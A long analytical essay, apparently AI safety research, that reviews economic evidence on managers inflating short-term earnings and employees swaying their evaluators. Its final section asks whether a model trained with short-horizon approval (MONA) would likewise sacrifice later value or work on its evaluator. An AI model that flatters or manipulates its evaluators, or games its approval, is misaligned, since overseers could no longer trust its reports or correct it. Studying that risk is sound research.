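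In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), Stein showed that the argument fails even when investors are fully rational. In his model, a firm's natural earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part, such as income from a lucky order. Nobody can see the two parts separately, so investors raise their forecasts somewhat whenever earnings go up.

Managers can add to this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's. For example, they can sell an asset too early or skip an investment that would have paid well. Reported earnings are then

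$$e_t = e_t^{n} + b_t - c(b_{t-1})$$

Here $e_t^{n}$ is natural earnings in year $t$, $b_t$ is the amount borrowed this year, and $c(b_{t-1})$ is what last year's borrowing costs the firm now. The first dollar borrowed costs $1+r$ a year later, where $r$ is the yearly return investors require. Each further dollar costs more, because managers give up the least valuable projects first. The firm is therefore worth most when managers borrow nothing. Investors cannot see how much managers borrow.

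Each year, managers sell a fraction $\pi$ of their shares at the current price and keep the rest. Stein mentions other reasons why managers might care about today's price, including the risk of a takeover, a need to issue new shares, and pay that depends on the share price. They go on borrowing until

$$c'(b)=\frac{1+r}{1-\pi}\left(1+\frac{\pi\alpha_0}{r}\right)$$

The left side is next year's cost of the last dollar borrowed. The weight $\alpha_0$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly this year's earnings affect investors' forecasts. If $\pi$ is zero, the right side is $1+r$ and managers borrow nothing. They borrow more if they care more about the current price or if investors give current earnings more weight.

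### One honest year

Suppose $r$ is 10%, $\pi$ is 20% and $\alpha_0$ is 0.5, which is the weight when lasting changes in earnings have half the variance of passing ones. The formula gives 2.75, so managers keep borrowing until one more dollar today costs $2.75 next year. If the cost of borrowing is $1.1b + 0.0825b^2$, in millions of dollars, they borrow $10 million each year and lose $19.25 million the year after. These numbers make the arithmetic easy but exaggerate the likely size of the effect.

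If natural earnings are $100 million every year, the firm reports 100 + 10 − 19.25 = $90.75 million. Investors know what managers in this position do, so they add back $9.25 million and correctly infer natural earnings of $100 million. The firm loses $9.25 million a year without misleading anyone.

Suppose a manager stops borrowing for one year. The firm still bears the cost of last year's borrowing, so it reports $80.75 million. Investors cannot see that the manager has stopped, so they add back the usual $9.25 million and conclude that natural earnings have dropped to $90 million. They lower their forecast for every future year by $5 million, half of the missing $10 million. At a 10% return, that takes $50 million off the value of the shares.

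The table compares what the honest year is worth to the manager and to a shareholder who never sells. For simplicity, it treats each as owning the whole firm.

| Effect of one honest year, $ million | Manager | Shareholder who never sells |
|---|---|---|
| Lower earnings this year | −10 | −10 |
| Lower share price | −10 (20% of 50) | 0 |
| Earnings saved next year, in today's money | +14 (80% of 17.5) | +17.5 |
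| Total | −6 | +7.5 |

Honest reporting would benefit the permanent shareholder but hurt the manager. Managers and investors can't sustain it either, because if investors expected honest reports, a manager could gain the same $6 million by secretly borrowing 10. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better by cooperating but neither can rely on the other to do so.

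Investors already forecast as well as their information allows, so more foresight would not solve this. They would have to see the borrowing itself. Stein thinks they can see some kinds of investment, such as a new factory. They have more trouble recognizing investment in extra staff time for clients or in low prices meant to win customers, because the cost looks like ordinary spending or weak profits.

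He gives the example of Analog Devices, a semiconductor company that began funding small technology firms in 1980. At first, the company's profits did not include those firms' losses. After an accounting change in 1985 they did, and the losses averaged 18% of profits over the next three years. The company's investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then rose to $6.1 million in 1987, while its in-house research kept growing quickly.

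A single company is weak evidence, and Analog fits the model imperfectly. It reported the venture losses on a separate line, so investors could have told them apart from poor operating results.

### What executives told a survey

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed financial executives and received usable or partly usable answers from 401 firms. Of the executives surveyed, 78% said they would give up economic value for smooth earnings.

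That figure includes executives who would give up only a small amount of value, and it measures what they were willing to do, not how much value their firms had lost. The researchers emailed 3,174 members of an organisation for financial executives and got only 267 replies, or 8.4%. Another 134 people, about a fifth of those attending a conference, filled in a paper version there. Executives who worry a lot about reported earnings may have been more likely to answer.

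Graham and colleagues list further limits. People's stated beliefs may not match their actions, some may repeat what they learned in business school, and some may misunderstand the questions. Executives might also be reluctant to admit bad behaviour, though the researchers think the 78% figure makes this less of a worry.

Surveys are better for finding out why managers do this. The executives surveyed cared most about matching the profit for the same quarter a year earlier and the average forecast of stock analysts. Most thought they were right to sacrifice value to meet such a target, because missing it could cause turmoil in the market. They also preferred sacrificing value to adjusting the accounts, perhaps because recent accounting scandals had made such adjustments disreputable.

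Share prices sometimes fall sharply when a firm misses its target by a cent or two per share. Graham and colleagues suggest that investors may believe most firms can find the money to avoid a small miss, so they take one as a sign of hidden trouble. The honest manager in Stein's model has a very similar problem. Once investors expect everyone to inflate earnings, a manager who doesn't do it looks worse than they are.

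### Firms that only just meet the forecast

If managers did nothing special to meet analysts' forecasts, firms should narrowly miss them about as often as they narrowly meet or beat them. Errico, Lavia and Pollio (2023), in *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effect of Short-Termism*, examined 86,122 quarterly results from 2,205 US firms between 1990 and 2018. Profits clustered at or just above the forecast, with relatively few just below it. In 11% of cases, the firm beat the forecast by less than 0.01% of its total assets.

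The researchers then compared markups, or how far prices exceed costs, at firms that just met the forecast and firms that just missed it. Markup growth was 0.8 percentage points higher at the firms that just met it. The median quarterly change in markup, up or down, was about 3.3%. Sales growth was also about 1.1 points higher at the firms that just met the forecast, and their costs did not grow more slowly, which suggests that they raised prices.

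Stein had predicted this behaviour. If low prices today win customers who stay, then charging more raises current earnings at the expense of later ones, and investors will find this hard to recognise.

Errico and colleagues borrowed much of their approach from the economist Stephen Terry, who found that research spending grew more slowly at firms that narrowly met the same forecasts. His finding is consistent with the survey, which recorded managers' stated intentions rather than their spending.

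Comparing firms near the forecast is a good way to detect manipulation but a poor way to measure how much there is overall. A manager whose firm is far above the forecast has no need to raise prices, and one whose firm is far below may see no point. Errico and colleagues accept that their comparison does not give the average effect of short-term pressure, so they estimate it with an economic model, which requires many more assumptions.

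### When managers expect to sell

In Stein's formula, $\pi$ stands for how much managers care about today's price. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen came close to testing it in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017). Companies often pay chief executives in shares they cannot sell until a set date, when the shares "vest". Boards usually fix that date years in advance, so it is unlikely to depend on how good the firm's investment opportunities are that quarter.

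Edmans and colleagues found that spending on research and capital equipment grew more slowly in quarters when more of a chief executive's shares were due to vest. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of firms with different pay, because a firm with few good investments might also choose to pay its executives differently. Still, vesting dates are not randomly assigned, and a board could, for example, set them to coincide with the planned end of a large project.

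In *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (2017), Flammer and Bansal studied shareholder proposals to lengthen executives' horizons by tying their pay to long-term results. They concentrated on proposals that narrowly passed or failed. A firm where 51% of votes favour a proposal is probably much like one where 49% do, so it is largely a matter of chance which of them adopts it.

Firms where the proposal narrowly passed later had higher value and better operating performance. They also invested more in innovation and in relationships with employees, customers and others. This helps interpret the vesting result, because if managers under short-term pressure cut only wasteful projects, longer-term pay would have encouraged waste and should have made firms perform worse. However, the method applies only to firms where shareholders were about evenly divided.

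### Reporting more often

Regulators have also changed how often managers face judgement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, describes its past reporting requirements in its 2026 proposal *Semiannual Reporting*. It has required annual reports since 1935. It required quarterly sales figures from 1946 to 1953, introduced half-yearly reports in 1955 and replaced them with quarterly reports in 1970.

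In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017) compared changes in investment at firms that began reporting more often between 1950 and 1970 with changes at other firms over the same period. Because the state of the economy affects both groups, this comparison helps to separate its effect from that of reporting.

Firms that had to report more often cut annual capital investment by about 1.5 to 1.9% of their total assets, according to Accounting Today's *Researchers find quarterly reporting leads to corporate myopia*. For a firm with $1 billion in assets, that is about $15 million to $19 million less investment a year.

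CPA Practice Advisor reports that operating efficiency and sales growth also declined after firms cut investment. If closer scrutiny had only stopped managers from wasting money, the firms should have become more efficient. Kraft and colleagues conclude that short-sighted management is the most likely explanation.

The result raises a difficulty for Stein's account, because he thought capital investment was the spending investors could see most easily. The old half-yearly reports may partly explain the result. They covered mainly sales and profit, with no cash-flow statement or detailed balance sheet, so investors could not have used them to follow a firm's spending during the year.

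Some later research is consistent with the American result. The SEC cites a study by Ernstberger and colleagues, which found that European firms required to switch from half-yearly to quarterly reports did more real earnings management, including overproducing and cutting optional spending. Overproduction can raise reported profit for a while because it spreads fixed costs over more goods, some of which stay in stock. Fu and colleagues found less innovation at firms that reported more often.

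In the United Kingdom, by contrast, requiring companies to publish quarterly statements had no statistically significant effect on their investment. The requirement began in 2007 and ended in 2014, and Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal studied both changes in a 2017 report for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. They found that more analysts followed firms after the requirement began, and that companies that stopped publishing quarterly information after it ended lost some of that coverage.

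This is evidence against a general rule that frequent reporting makes managers short-sighted, but weaker evidence against Stein's model. British firms only had to describe important events and their general financial position. As the SEC notes, a later paper by Nallareddy and colleagues found that many of them gave no sales or earnings figures. In Stein's model, managers sacrifice later value to raise a number that investors use, so a statement without such a number gives them little to inflate.

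The evidence from Singapore is harder to dismiss because quarterly reporting there applied only to companies above a certain size, so Kajüter and colleagues could compare firms just above and just below the threshold. They found no sign of short-sighted investment. But quarterly reporting reduced the value of smaller firms without clear gains in information, which suggests that its burden can be harmful even when it doesn't distort investment.

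Together, these results suggest that reporting frequency by itself is not the most important factor. The content of the report and how much the manager stands to gain from today's price also matter.

### Does the damage show up in the economy?

The economist Steven Kaplan argued in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018) that the total loss might be small even if some managers sacrifice value. Critics have complained about corporate short-termism since at least the early 1980s. If they had been right, he reasoned, American firms would be doing badly by now, but their profits have been high. Investors who buy private companies would also have found many neglected long-term projects and earned unusually large returns on them.

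A commentary in Fortune (2025) makes a simpler version of the argument, pointing out that Amazon, Google and Meta report every quarter and still spend billions a year on long-term projects.

Stein's model partly explains the examples of successful firms. For a company whose future depends on products it has not yet developed, such as a start-up, this year's earnings are a poor guide to later ones, so $\alpha_0$ is low and managers gain little by inflating this year's figure. Large technology companies are no longer start-ups, but investors may still judge them partly on products that do not yet earn much. The pressure to inflate current earnings should be stronger at mature firms with predictable profits.

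High profits across an economy don't rule out short-termism either. In Errico and colleagues' economic model, short-term pressure raises an average firm's profits by 5.76% because the firm charges more, but it also leaves the firm with fewer customers in the long run.

Kaplan's argument is harder to answer. If public companies regularly turned down excellent projects, private investors should want them. But many of the lost investments, such as good service to existing customers, may not be separate projects that an outsider could buy.

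Other evidence cited on both sides is less informative than it looks. Share prices usually rise when a company announces new investment. The economist Michael Jensen took this to mean that managers had no reason to invest too little, but Stein showed that this does not follow, because if managers accept only projects with very high returns, the few they announce will be especially good news. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* mentions survey evidence that firms do demand higher returns from new projects than their cost of capital would justify. The model predicts this, but firms could also have other reasons, such as caution about managers' optimistic forecasts.

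### Targets as a curb on empire-building

Short-term pressure may also do some good. Managers sometimes expand a firm for the status or power of running a larger one, even if the expansion does not benefit its owners. Economists call this empire-building. A manager who has to meet a quarterly profit target has less money to spend on it.

The same accounting data can often support either view. Kaplan had earlier found that firms tended to reduce both costs and investment after a leveraged buyout, in which investors buy a company largely with borrowed money. Jensen's followers would see managers finally giving up wasteful projects. Stein thought firms might also be giving up good ones, and that higher profit margins after a buyout could come partly from abandoning low prices that would have won customers.

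In Errico and colleagues' model, the manager sets prices lower than the owners want in order to build a large customer base, so the board penalizes the manager for missing analysts' forecasts. This pressure benefits an individual firm's owners, but the researchers estimate that across the economy it raises markups by about 8%, reduces consumers' welfare by about 4% and lowers the total value of listed companies by about 9%, or $3.1 trillion.

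These totals depend on the model's assumptions. When the researchers changed some of them, the estimated rise in markups ranged from about 7 to 12%, and the loss to consumers from about 4 to 6%. The model also assumes empire-building, so it cannot prove that boards set targets to prevent it. But it shows that owners could knowingly accept some manipulation of a target because the target prevents something they consider worse.

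There is also more direct evidence that reports can restrain managers. The SEC cites work by Downar and colleagues suggesting that shareholders who receive information more often are better able to stop managers from misusing a firm's resources. It also cites a theoretical paper by Gigler and colleagues in which frequent reports both discourage bad investments and encourage short-sightedness. Which effect is larger may well differ between firms.

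### The SEC's proposal

This dispute now has a practical test in the United States. In 2018, the Trump administration asked the SEC to consider replacing quarterly reports with half-yearly ones. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing the Frequency of Quarterly Earnings Reports* (2022) says the SEC studied the question but had not changed the requirement four years later. In May 2026, the SEC proposed letting each company choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports, but it had not adopted the change by late November.

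The SEC sees some evidence that less frequent reporting could reduce short-termism, but describes the research on firms' actual decisions as mixed. It doubts that the change would do much for investments that take five or ten years to pay off, and thinks that executive pay and companies' own profit forecasts may matter more. Its firmest estimate is that replacing three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report would cut an average company's preparation and filing costs from about $330,000 to $132,000 a year.

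Zach (2026) writes in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent* that the proposal has attracted more opposition than any previous federal rule proposal. *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (Keep It Quarterly, 2026), a page from a campaign against the change, reports more than 200,000 comments and cites a tracker at Ohio State University that found 99% of them opposed. The SEC's chairman responded that the letters reflected a misunderstanding of the proposal.

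Most of the objections concern information, not managers' horizons. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the CFA Institute and two other professional bodies warned that half-yearly reports would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients. *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back* (Persson, 2026) raises the concern that giving companies more options would make reporting less standardised. In *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026), a group of Wharton professors argue that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

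These objections could all be right even if quarterly reports do make managers short-sighted. Longer gaps between reports give managers more time to hide mistakes, and give investors with private sources of information a bigger advantage over others. The SEC acknowledges both risks. It argues that investors would pressure companies that disclosed too little, but concedes that managers may choose to disclose less than would be best for the market.

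If the SEC adopts the rule, comparing companies that switch with companies that don't will reveal less than Kraft and colleagues' comparison did. Regulators forced many of the earlier changes, whereas companies would now choose for themselves. A young biotechnology firm without sales might switch because quarterly profits never mattered much to its investors, and a firm expecting bad news might switch to delay reporting it. Neither would reliably show how managers at an ordinary company would behave with fewer reports.

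Many companies might also keep announcing their earnings every quarter, and *Do We Need Mandatory Quarterly Reporting?*, from NC State's Poole College of Management, gives this as a reason not to fear the change. When Austria ended its requirement for quarterly reports, only a few firms stopped publishing them, though most left out the explanatory notes, according to research that the SEC cites. If American companies do the same, their managers will have just as much reason to inflate each quarter's profit, and investors will have less detail to help them notice.

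## How people judged on approval work on their judges

Most of the managers described so far were trying to raise a number, whereas short-horizon approval depends on an evaluator's judgement. A manager who wants to raise reported profit has to change the business or its accounts, but an employee who wants a better review can change the reviewer's opinion without changing the work. In some ways, though, people are harder to fool, because a reviewer who spots a trick can mark it down, while the trick would keep working under a formula.

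### Why a sensible boss can't ignore lobbying

Economists use the term "influence activities" for effort that employees spend on swaying their evaluator instead of working. In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, Milgrom (1988) traced them to decisions that managers are free to make after hiring someone, such as who moves to a new branch. Contracts seldom compensate the workers who lose out, and changing jobs is costly, so workers spend time trying to influence the decision.

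Milgrom and John Roberts explained why it is difficult for managers to ignore all lobbying in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990). Managers rely on employees for information, and the employees who know most about a decision are often the ones it affects. The US Congress, for example, has to ask the armed forces what they need. Congress knows that officers may slant their requests, but it can't tell how much of a request comes from rivalry between the services, how much from personal ambition and how much from real concern about security.

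Managers also have trouble keeping a promise to ignore influence. Suppose a firm announces that it will promote whoever is most productive this year. By the end of the year it has the benefit of that work, and it would rather promote whoever looks best qualified for the new job. Employees foresee this, so they spend the year working on their credentials. Milgrom and Roberts argue that this happens even if the people in charge are honest and intelligent.

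### Telling the boss what the boss already thinks

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed how a firm that wants the truth can end up paying for agreement. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model. A boss wants to know some quantity $X$, such as how many weeks a supplier will take to deliver. The boss has a rough estimate $B$, and an employee can investigate and produce another, $S$. If nobody will ever learn $X$, the boss can't reward accuracy directly, but can pay the employee more when $S$ is close to $B$.

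This works well as long as the employee doesn't know $B$. If both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, the expected squared gap between them is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(S-B)^2\right]=\mathrm{Var}(S-X)+\mathrm{Var}(B-X)$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}$ is the average squared error of each estimate. Suppose the boss's typical error is 2 weeks, and the employee's is 3 weeks after a careless investigation and 1 week after a careful one. The expected squared gap is 9 + 4 = 13 for careless work and 1 + 4 = 5 for careful work, so the scheme rewards care. But an employee who finds out the boss's estimate and repeats it gets a gap of zero without investigating. Even an employee who has investigated carefully gains by moving the reported estimate closer to the boss's.

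The employee in this model conforms because the boss has nothing better than their own opinion to check the work against, not because the boss enjoys flattery. An evaluator giving short-horizon approval is in much the same position. Prendergast concluded that firms may sometimes do best to avoid incentive pay, so that workers have no reason to be dishonest.

The model also implies that bosses should hide their opinions until the report is in. Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. It suggests that this is because these bosses have bosses too, who may think less of managers whose subordinates disagree with them. This is speculation, but if it is right, some evaluators benefit from conformity and have little reason to discourage it.

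An adviser can mislead even without wanting a bonus. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who largely shares the decision-maker's preferences among several projects but doesn't care how the decision-maker would benefit from rejecting them all. The adviser sometimes recommends a project that looks better even though a different one would be better for both of them. For example, an engineer might propose a new machine because the boss would probably turn down a dull but more valuable repair.

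### Hiding the evaluator from Chinese state employees

Economists had little rigorous evidence on influence activities until de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) published *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*. They ran a field experiment with two Chinese provincial governments and all 3,785 graduates employed by those governments under a national programme. The graduates worked in rural townships as clerks, teachers and nurses on two-year contracts. Each was assigned work by two supervisors of equal official rank, a party leader and an administrative leader. Most graduates wanted a permanent post, and only one supervisor's review counted towards getting it.

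The researchers picked that supervisor at random. At the start of the year, they told two-thirds of the graduates who it was, but they did not tell the other third until the end. They did not tell the supervisors in either group.

A simple model explains why this might matter. Supervisor $j$ gives a score of

$$Y_j=\alpha X+x_j+u_j$$

Here $X$ is work that both supervisors value, $x_j$ is work that only supervisor $j$ assigns or sees, and $u_j$ is personal favours for that supervisor. The organisation benefits from both kinds of work but not from the favours. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, an hour of shared work adds 0.8 to the score, whoever the evaluator is. An hour of tasks or favours for one supervisor adds 1 if that supervisor is the evaluator and nothing otherwise. A graduate who knows which supervisor will evaluate them therefore gains more from pleasing that supervisor. A graduate who has to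 guess can expect only 0.5 from pleasing either one, so shared work adds more on average. In the full model, each activity gets more tiring the more a graduate does of it, so graduates shift only part of their time.

When graduates knew which of their two supervisors was the evaluator, that supervisor scored them about 0.15 points higher on a seven-point scale than the other did. Switching the evaluator role from one supervisor to the other moved the gap between their scores by 0.31 points, or 0.24 standard deviations. The researchers found no such difference when graduates did not know who the evaluator was.

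Hiding the evaluator also seems to have improved the graduates' work:

| Measure | Change when the evaluator was hidden |
|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1 to 7) | +0.22 |
| Other supervisor's rating (1 to 7) | +0.22 |
| Evaluator's rating (1 to 7) | +0.05, not statistically significant |
| Monthly pay | +49 yuan, or about 2.3% |

The rise in colleagues' ratings was about as large as the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Basic pay was fixed, so the extra pay came from bonuses, which depended on things like attendance and overtime. Nurses earned about 116 yuan more a month, equal to the pay for nearly six extra night shifts, but there were only 193 of them and the estimate is imprecise.

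The evaluators' own scores barely changed, because evaluators gained from the extra shared work but lost some of the special attention. Someone who looked only at those scores would have missed most of the improvement. This is a problem for any scheme that uses an evaluator's approval to check whether that approval is working.

### Was it manipulation?

The clearest effects were on what the graduates worked on. Graduates who knew who their evaluator was were 7 percentage points more likely to say that the evaluator had assigned their most important task than to say so of a supervisor who wasn't evaluating them. They also improved more in the areas that the evaluator considered important. Economists count this as a "productive" influence activity, but it is real work, so it isn't manipulation in the sense used here. It is closer to neglecting work that nobody scores.

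The evidence for flattery and favours is less direct. Fifteen percent of graduates said handling relationships with supervisors was the hardest part of the job, and hiding the evaluator's identity reduced this share by 3 percentage points. Evaluators from the same home county as the graduate gave scores 0.19 points higher, but only when the graduate knew who the evaluator was. The evaluators could favour people from home in either case, so the graduates' behaviour probably made the difference. De Janvry and colleagues could not observe favours directly and do not claim to know how common they were.

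The researchers also tried to rule out other explanations. Some evaluators might have discovered their role and become kinder, but about 65% of supervisors in the informed group said they hadn't known until after they gave their scores, and the difference in scores was almost the same whether they knew or not. Graduates who had to guess their evaluator might have flattered both supervisors, but this would not explain their higher bonuses or their colleagues' better opinion of them. Graduates who were told their evaluator might have given up if that supervisor was hostile. But the researchers had asked each graduate beforehand which supervisor they preferred, and hiding the evaluator still helped when the comparison included only informed graduates who got their preferred one.

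The main finding is fairly firm for this programme. About a quarter of the graduates left the study, mostly because they or their supervisors changed jobs, but hiding the evaluator did not affect how many left. De Janvry and colleagues have also released their data and code, so others can check the analysis. However, the experiment changed whom graduates tried to please, not how far ahead anyone looked.

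### Popular teachers and later grades

Student ratings are a closer match to short-horizon approval, because students judge a course before they know how well it has prepared them for the next one. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) compared such ratings with later results for 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007.

The academy assigns students to instructors at random, so popular instructors don't attract better students. Everyone teaching introductory calculus used the same syllabus and exams. Each instructor marked one exam question for every student, so a lenient marker could not favour their own class. The students then had to take further courses in mathematics, science and engineering, whether or not they had liked calculus. The researchers could therefore estimate how much each instructor helped students in calculus and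 how much in the later courses.

Students of higher-rated instructors tended to do better in calculus but worse in later courses. The rank correlation between an instructor's ratings and effect on students' results was 0.36 for calculus and −0.31 for later courses. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and −1 opposite ones.) Even when students rated how much they had learned, higher ratings went with worse later results. The instructor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the ratings and seventh for calculus results.

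These effects are small. Having an instructor one standard deviation better than average raises a student's results by about 5% of a standard deviation. It is also less certain that instructors who help most in calculus do harm later. The rank correlation between the two effects is −0.68, but the underlying statistical model implies a correlation of only about −0.15, which is not significantly different from zero. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered more subjects, Carrell and West made a weaker claim about ratings, calling them "poor predictors" of later achievement.

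The study also doesn't show that anyone set out to mislead students. Instructors saw the exam in advance, and less experienced ones may have taught more narrowly to it. Their students did better in calculus but worse in later courses than students of more experienced instructors. Carrell and West mention other possible explanations, such as students working harder in later courses to make up for a disappointing calculus grade.

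For short-horizon approval, this is mainly a warning about evaluators' foresight, not about manipulation. Students taking their first calculus course are probably worse than an expert at judging what will help them later, and they weren't asked to predict their engineering grades.

### Talking the forecast down

Company managers can also influence the standard that people judge them by. Stock analysts often ask a finance chief for guidance on the coming quarter's profit, then compare the actual profit with their forecasts. Suppose analysts expect $1.05 a share and the finance chief expects $1.00. If the finance chief persuades them to lower their forecast to $0.99, a profit of $1.00 will count as a success instead of a failure.

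When analysts are too optimistic, managers who talk their forecasts down give investors better information. This becomes manipulation when managers push a forecast below what they really expect. *The 'Numbers Game' in The Pre-and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Eras* (2008) treats managing expectations as one of three ways to meet a target, along with adjusting the accounts and real earnings management.

Rajgopal, one of the researchers behind the survey of finance executives, explains in *Myopic Managerial Behaviour Induced by Financial Reporting* (2011) that a finance chief can't keep lowering expectations, because analysts see frequent downward revisions as a sign of weakness. In a study with two colleagues, Rajgopal also found that chief executives and finance chiefs who missed quarterly forecasts had their bonuses and share awards cut, and sometimes risked losing their jobs.

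Some firms stopped giving guidance altogether, saying they wanted to focus on long-term growth, and several cited Warren Buffett's influence. Rajgopal and two other colleagues found that such firms had often been missing forecasts and that their share prices had been falling for a year. Rajgopal concludes that the managers were trying to avoid looking incompetent. This may be too harsh on some of them, but the findings show that a manager's stated reason for changing how people judge them is weak evidence of the real one.

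### From the accounts to the business

The most direct human evidence of relocation comes from the United States after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened companies' internal controls and required top executives to certify financial statements. This made it riskier to manipulate accruals, which are entries that record income or costs at a different time from the cash. For example, a firm with $1 million of sales on credit could add $30,000 to the year's profit by lowering its estimate of unpaid bills from 5% to 2%, without changing anything in the business.

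In *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007) looked for both accrual-based and real earnings management at 8,157 US firms from 1987 to 2005. They estimated each firm's normal accruals from its industry, sales growth and equipment, and treated the rest as a sign of manipulation. For real earnings management, they looked for unusual levels of production costs, optional spending and cash flow.

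Suspicious accruals increased until the Act and then fell, while real earnings management increased after it. The same shift appeared among firms that had only just avoided a loss, matched the previous year's profit or met analysts' forecasts. After the Act, these firms used accruals less and real earnings management more than similar firms had before it.

Rajgopal explains that managers might switch because auditors check whether a firm has reported its decisions correctly, but usually not whether the decisions were wise. A finance chief who wants to save on research will also avoid cutting it below last year's level, because that would be too obvious. It is safer to spend less than the firm had planned, since outsiders can't see the plan. The new form of manipulation is therefore harder to detect, and it probably costs shareholders more because it changes the business itself.

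The Act may not have caused this change. It applied to US public companies generally, so the study had no similar group of unaffected firms for comparison. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that bad publicity and prosecutions could also have reduced accounting manipulation. Pay may have mattered too, because suspicious accruals had grown alongside executives' share-based pay. But in the version published in 2008, Cohen and colleagues report that unexercised options were associated with larger profit-raising accruals and newly granted options with smaller ones.

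The measures are also imperfect. More than half of the 12 firms examined for very high suspicious accruals had large write-offs or restructuring charges, which can have ordinary business causes. The combined measure of real earnings management was already high in 2000 and 2001, before the Act, so the two forms of manipulation rose together for a time. After the Act, production costs rose and optional spending fell relative to normal levels, as expected if managers were inflating profits. But cash flow also rose, which doesn't fit with heavy discounting to boost sales, although spending cuts could explain it.

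In *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020) tried to replicate the original results, with mixed success, and extended the analysis beyond 2005. Their findings supported many of the original conclusions, but the trends in both kinds of manipulation depended partly on how they did the analysis. They also found that firms' tendency to replace one kind with the other was weaker after the Act, so they warn against assuming that the two are substitutes.

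Some of the manipulation probably shifted to other kinds, but nobody knows how much of it disappeared instead. The Act made one kind of manipulation riskier without shortening the period over which investors judged managers. Its effects are therefore better evidence that manipulation can shift when one kind becomes riskier than that short-horizon approval would cause such a shift.

### Making evaluators harder to game

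Hiding the evaluator's identity is the best-supported remedy here, because de Janvry and colleagues tested it in a randomised experiment. It worked where two supervisors could judge the same person about equally well. They note that it might not help if one supervisor is a much better judge and the organisation can reliably choose that one. It would also do little against flattery that works on every possible evaluator, since the employee would not need to know whom to flatter.

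Organisations can also give evaluators less discretion. Milgrom recommended this for decisions that matter a lot to employees but little to the organisation. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of Japanese firms that promoted people largely by seniority and kept pay differences small. Employees could then take part in decisions without gaining much by slanting them. But fixed rules can put less qualified people in important jobs, and limits on communication can deprive managers of useful information.

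In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel (1993) argue that directly monitoring supervisors' decisions can backfire by creating yes-men. They expect firms to respond to favouritism by tying pay less closely to performance and setting rewards by bureaucratic rules. These are theoretical predictions, so they don't show how much favouritism such measures would prevent.

Another option is to combine an evaluator's judgement with measured results. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy analysed this in a 1994 model, in which judgement can correct for what an imperfect measure misses. In some circumstances, the combination works when neither would work alone. But employees in the model don't try to sway the evaluator, and the main danger is that the firm will break its promise to reward good work. The model therefore gives only indirect support for using measured results against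 flattery.

Later checks can reveal what approval ratings miss, as the Air Force Academy's follow-on courses did. Carrell and West did not test what would happen if instructors' pay depended on students' results in those courses, which would be outcome-based feedback rather than approval. A school could instead use later grades to find out which rating questions are misleading, without rewarding individual instructors for those grades. It could also write new exam questions each time, as the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal have proposed, so that instructors can't coach students on the answers.

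## Whether a model trained this way resembles a manager

Evidence about employees and their judges applies to a model only if the model is in a similar position. The inference is roughly that people judged at short intervals sacrifice later value and spend effort on their judges, so a model trained under MONA, which an evaluator also judges at short intervals, will do the same.

This follows only if the model shares whatever makes managers behave like this. Four features of a manager's position look relevant:

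1. The manager cares what happens after the evaluation.
2. The manager expects to face the same evaluator again.
3. The evaluator goes by present results, not by a forecast of where the manager's actions will lead.
4. The manager's aims, such as money, status or security, come from outside the incentive scheme.

Different kinds of manipulation depend on different features, so the comparison can hold for some and fail for others.

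### Working for next year's wage

In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström analysed "career concerns", or how hopes of future pay affect the way people work now. In his model, employers fix a manager's wage at the start of each year, so this year's results can't change this year's pay. The manager's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers see only the total and use it to estimate the manager's talent, which determines next year's wage.

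If the manager's career lasts two years, the manager works in the first year until

$$g'(a)=\gamma\varphi$$

The left side is how much the manager dislikes the last bit of effort, measured in dollars. On the right, $\gamma$ is how much the manager values a dollar next year compared with a dollar now, and $\varphi$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly output affects employers' estimate of talent. If talent and luck vary equally, $\varphi$ is 0.5, and with $\gamma$ at 0.9 the manager works until another dollar of output takes 45 cents' worth of effort. Employers aren't fooled, because they know how hard a manager in this position works and allow for it, much as Stein's investors allow for borrowed earnings.

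When $\gamma$ is 0, the manager makes no effort. Myopic training also sets the discount factor to 0, but it does reward the present step.

Employers judge Holmström's manager on one year's output, but the manager is thinking about the future wages that will depend on it. Several behaviours that economists have found in firms depend on this kind of foresight. A finance chief who talks analysts' forecasts down this month wants credit for beating them next quarter. Employees who polish their credentials all year are hoping for a promotion at the end of it.

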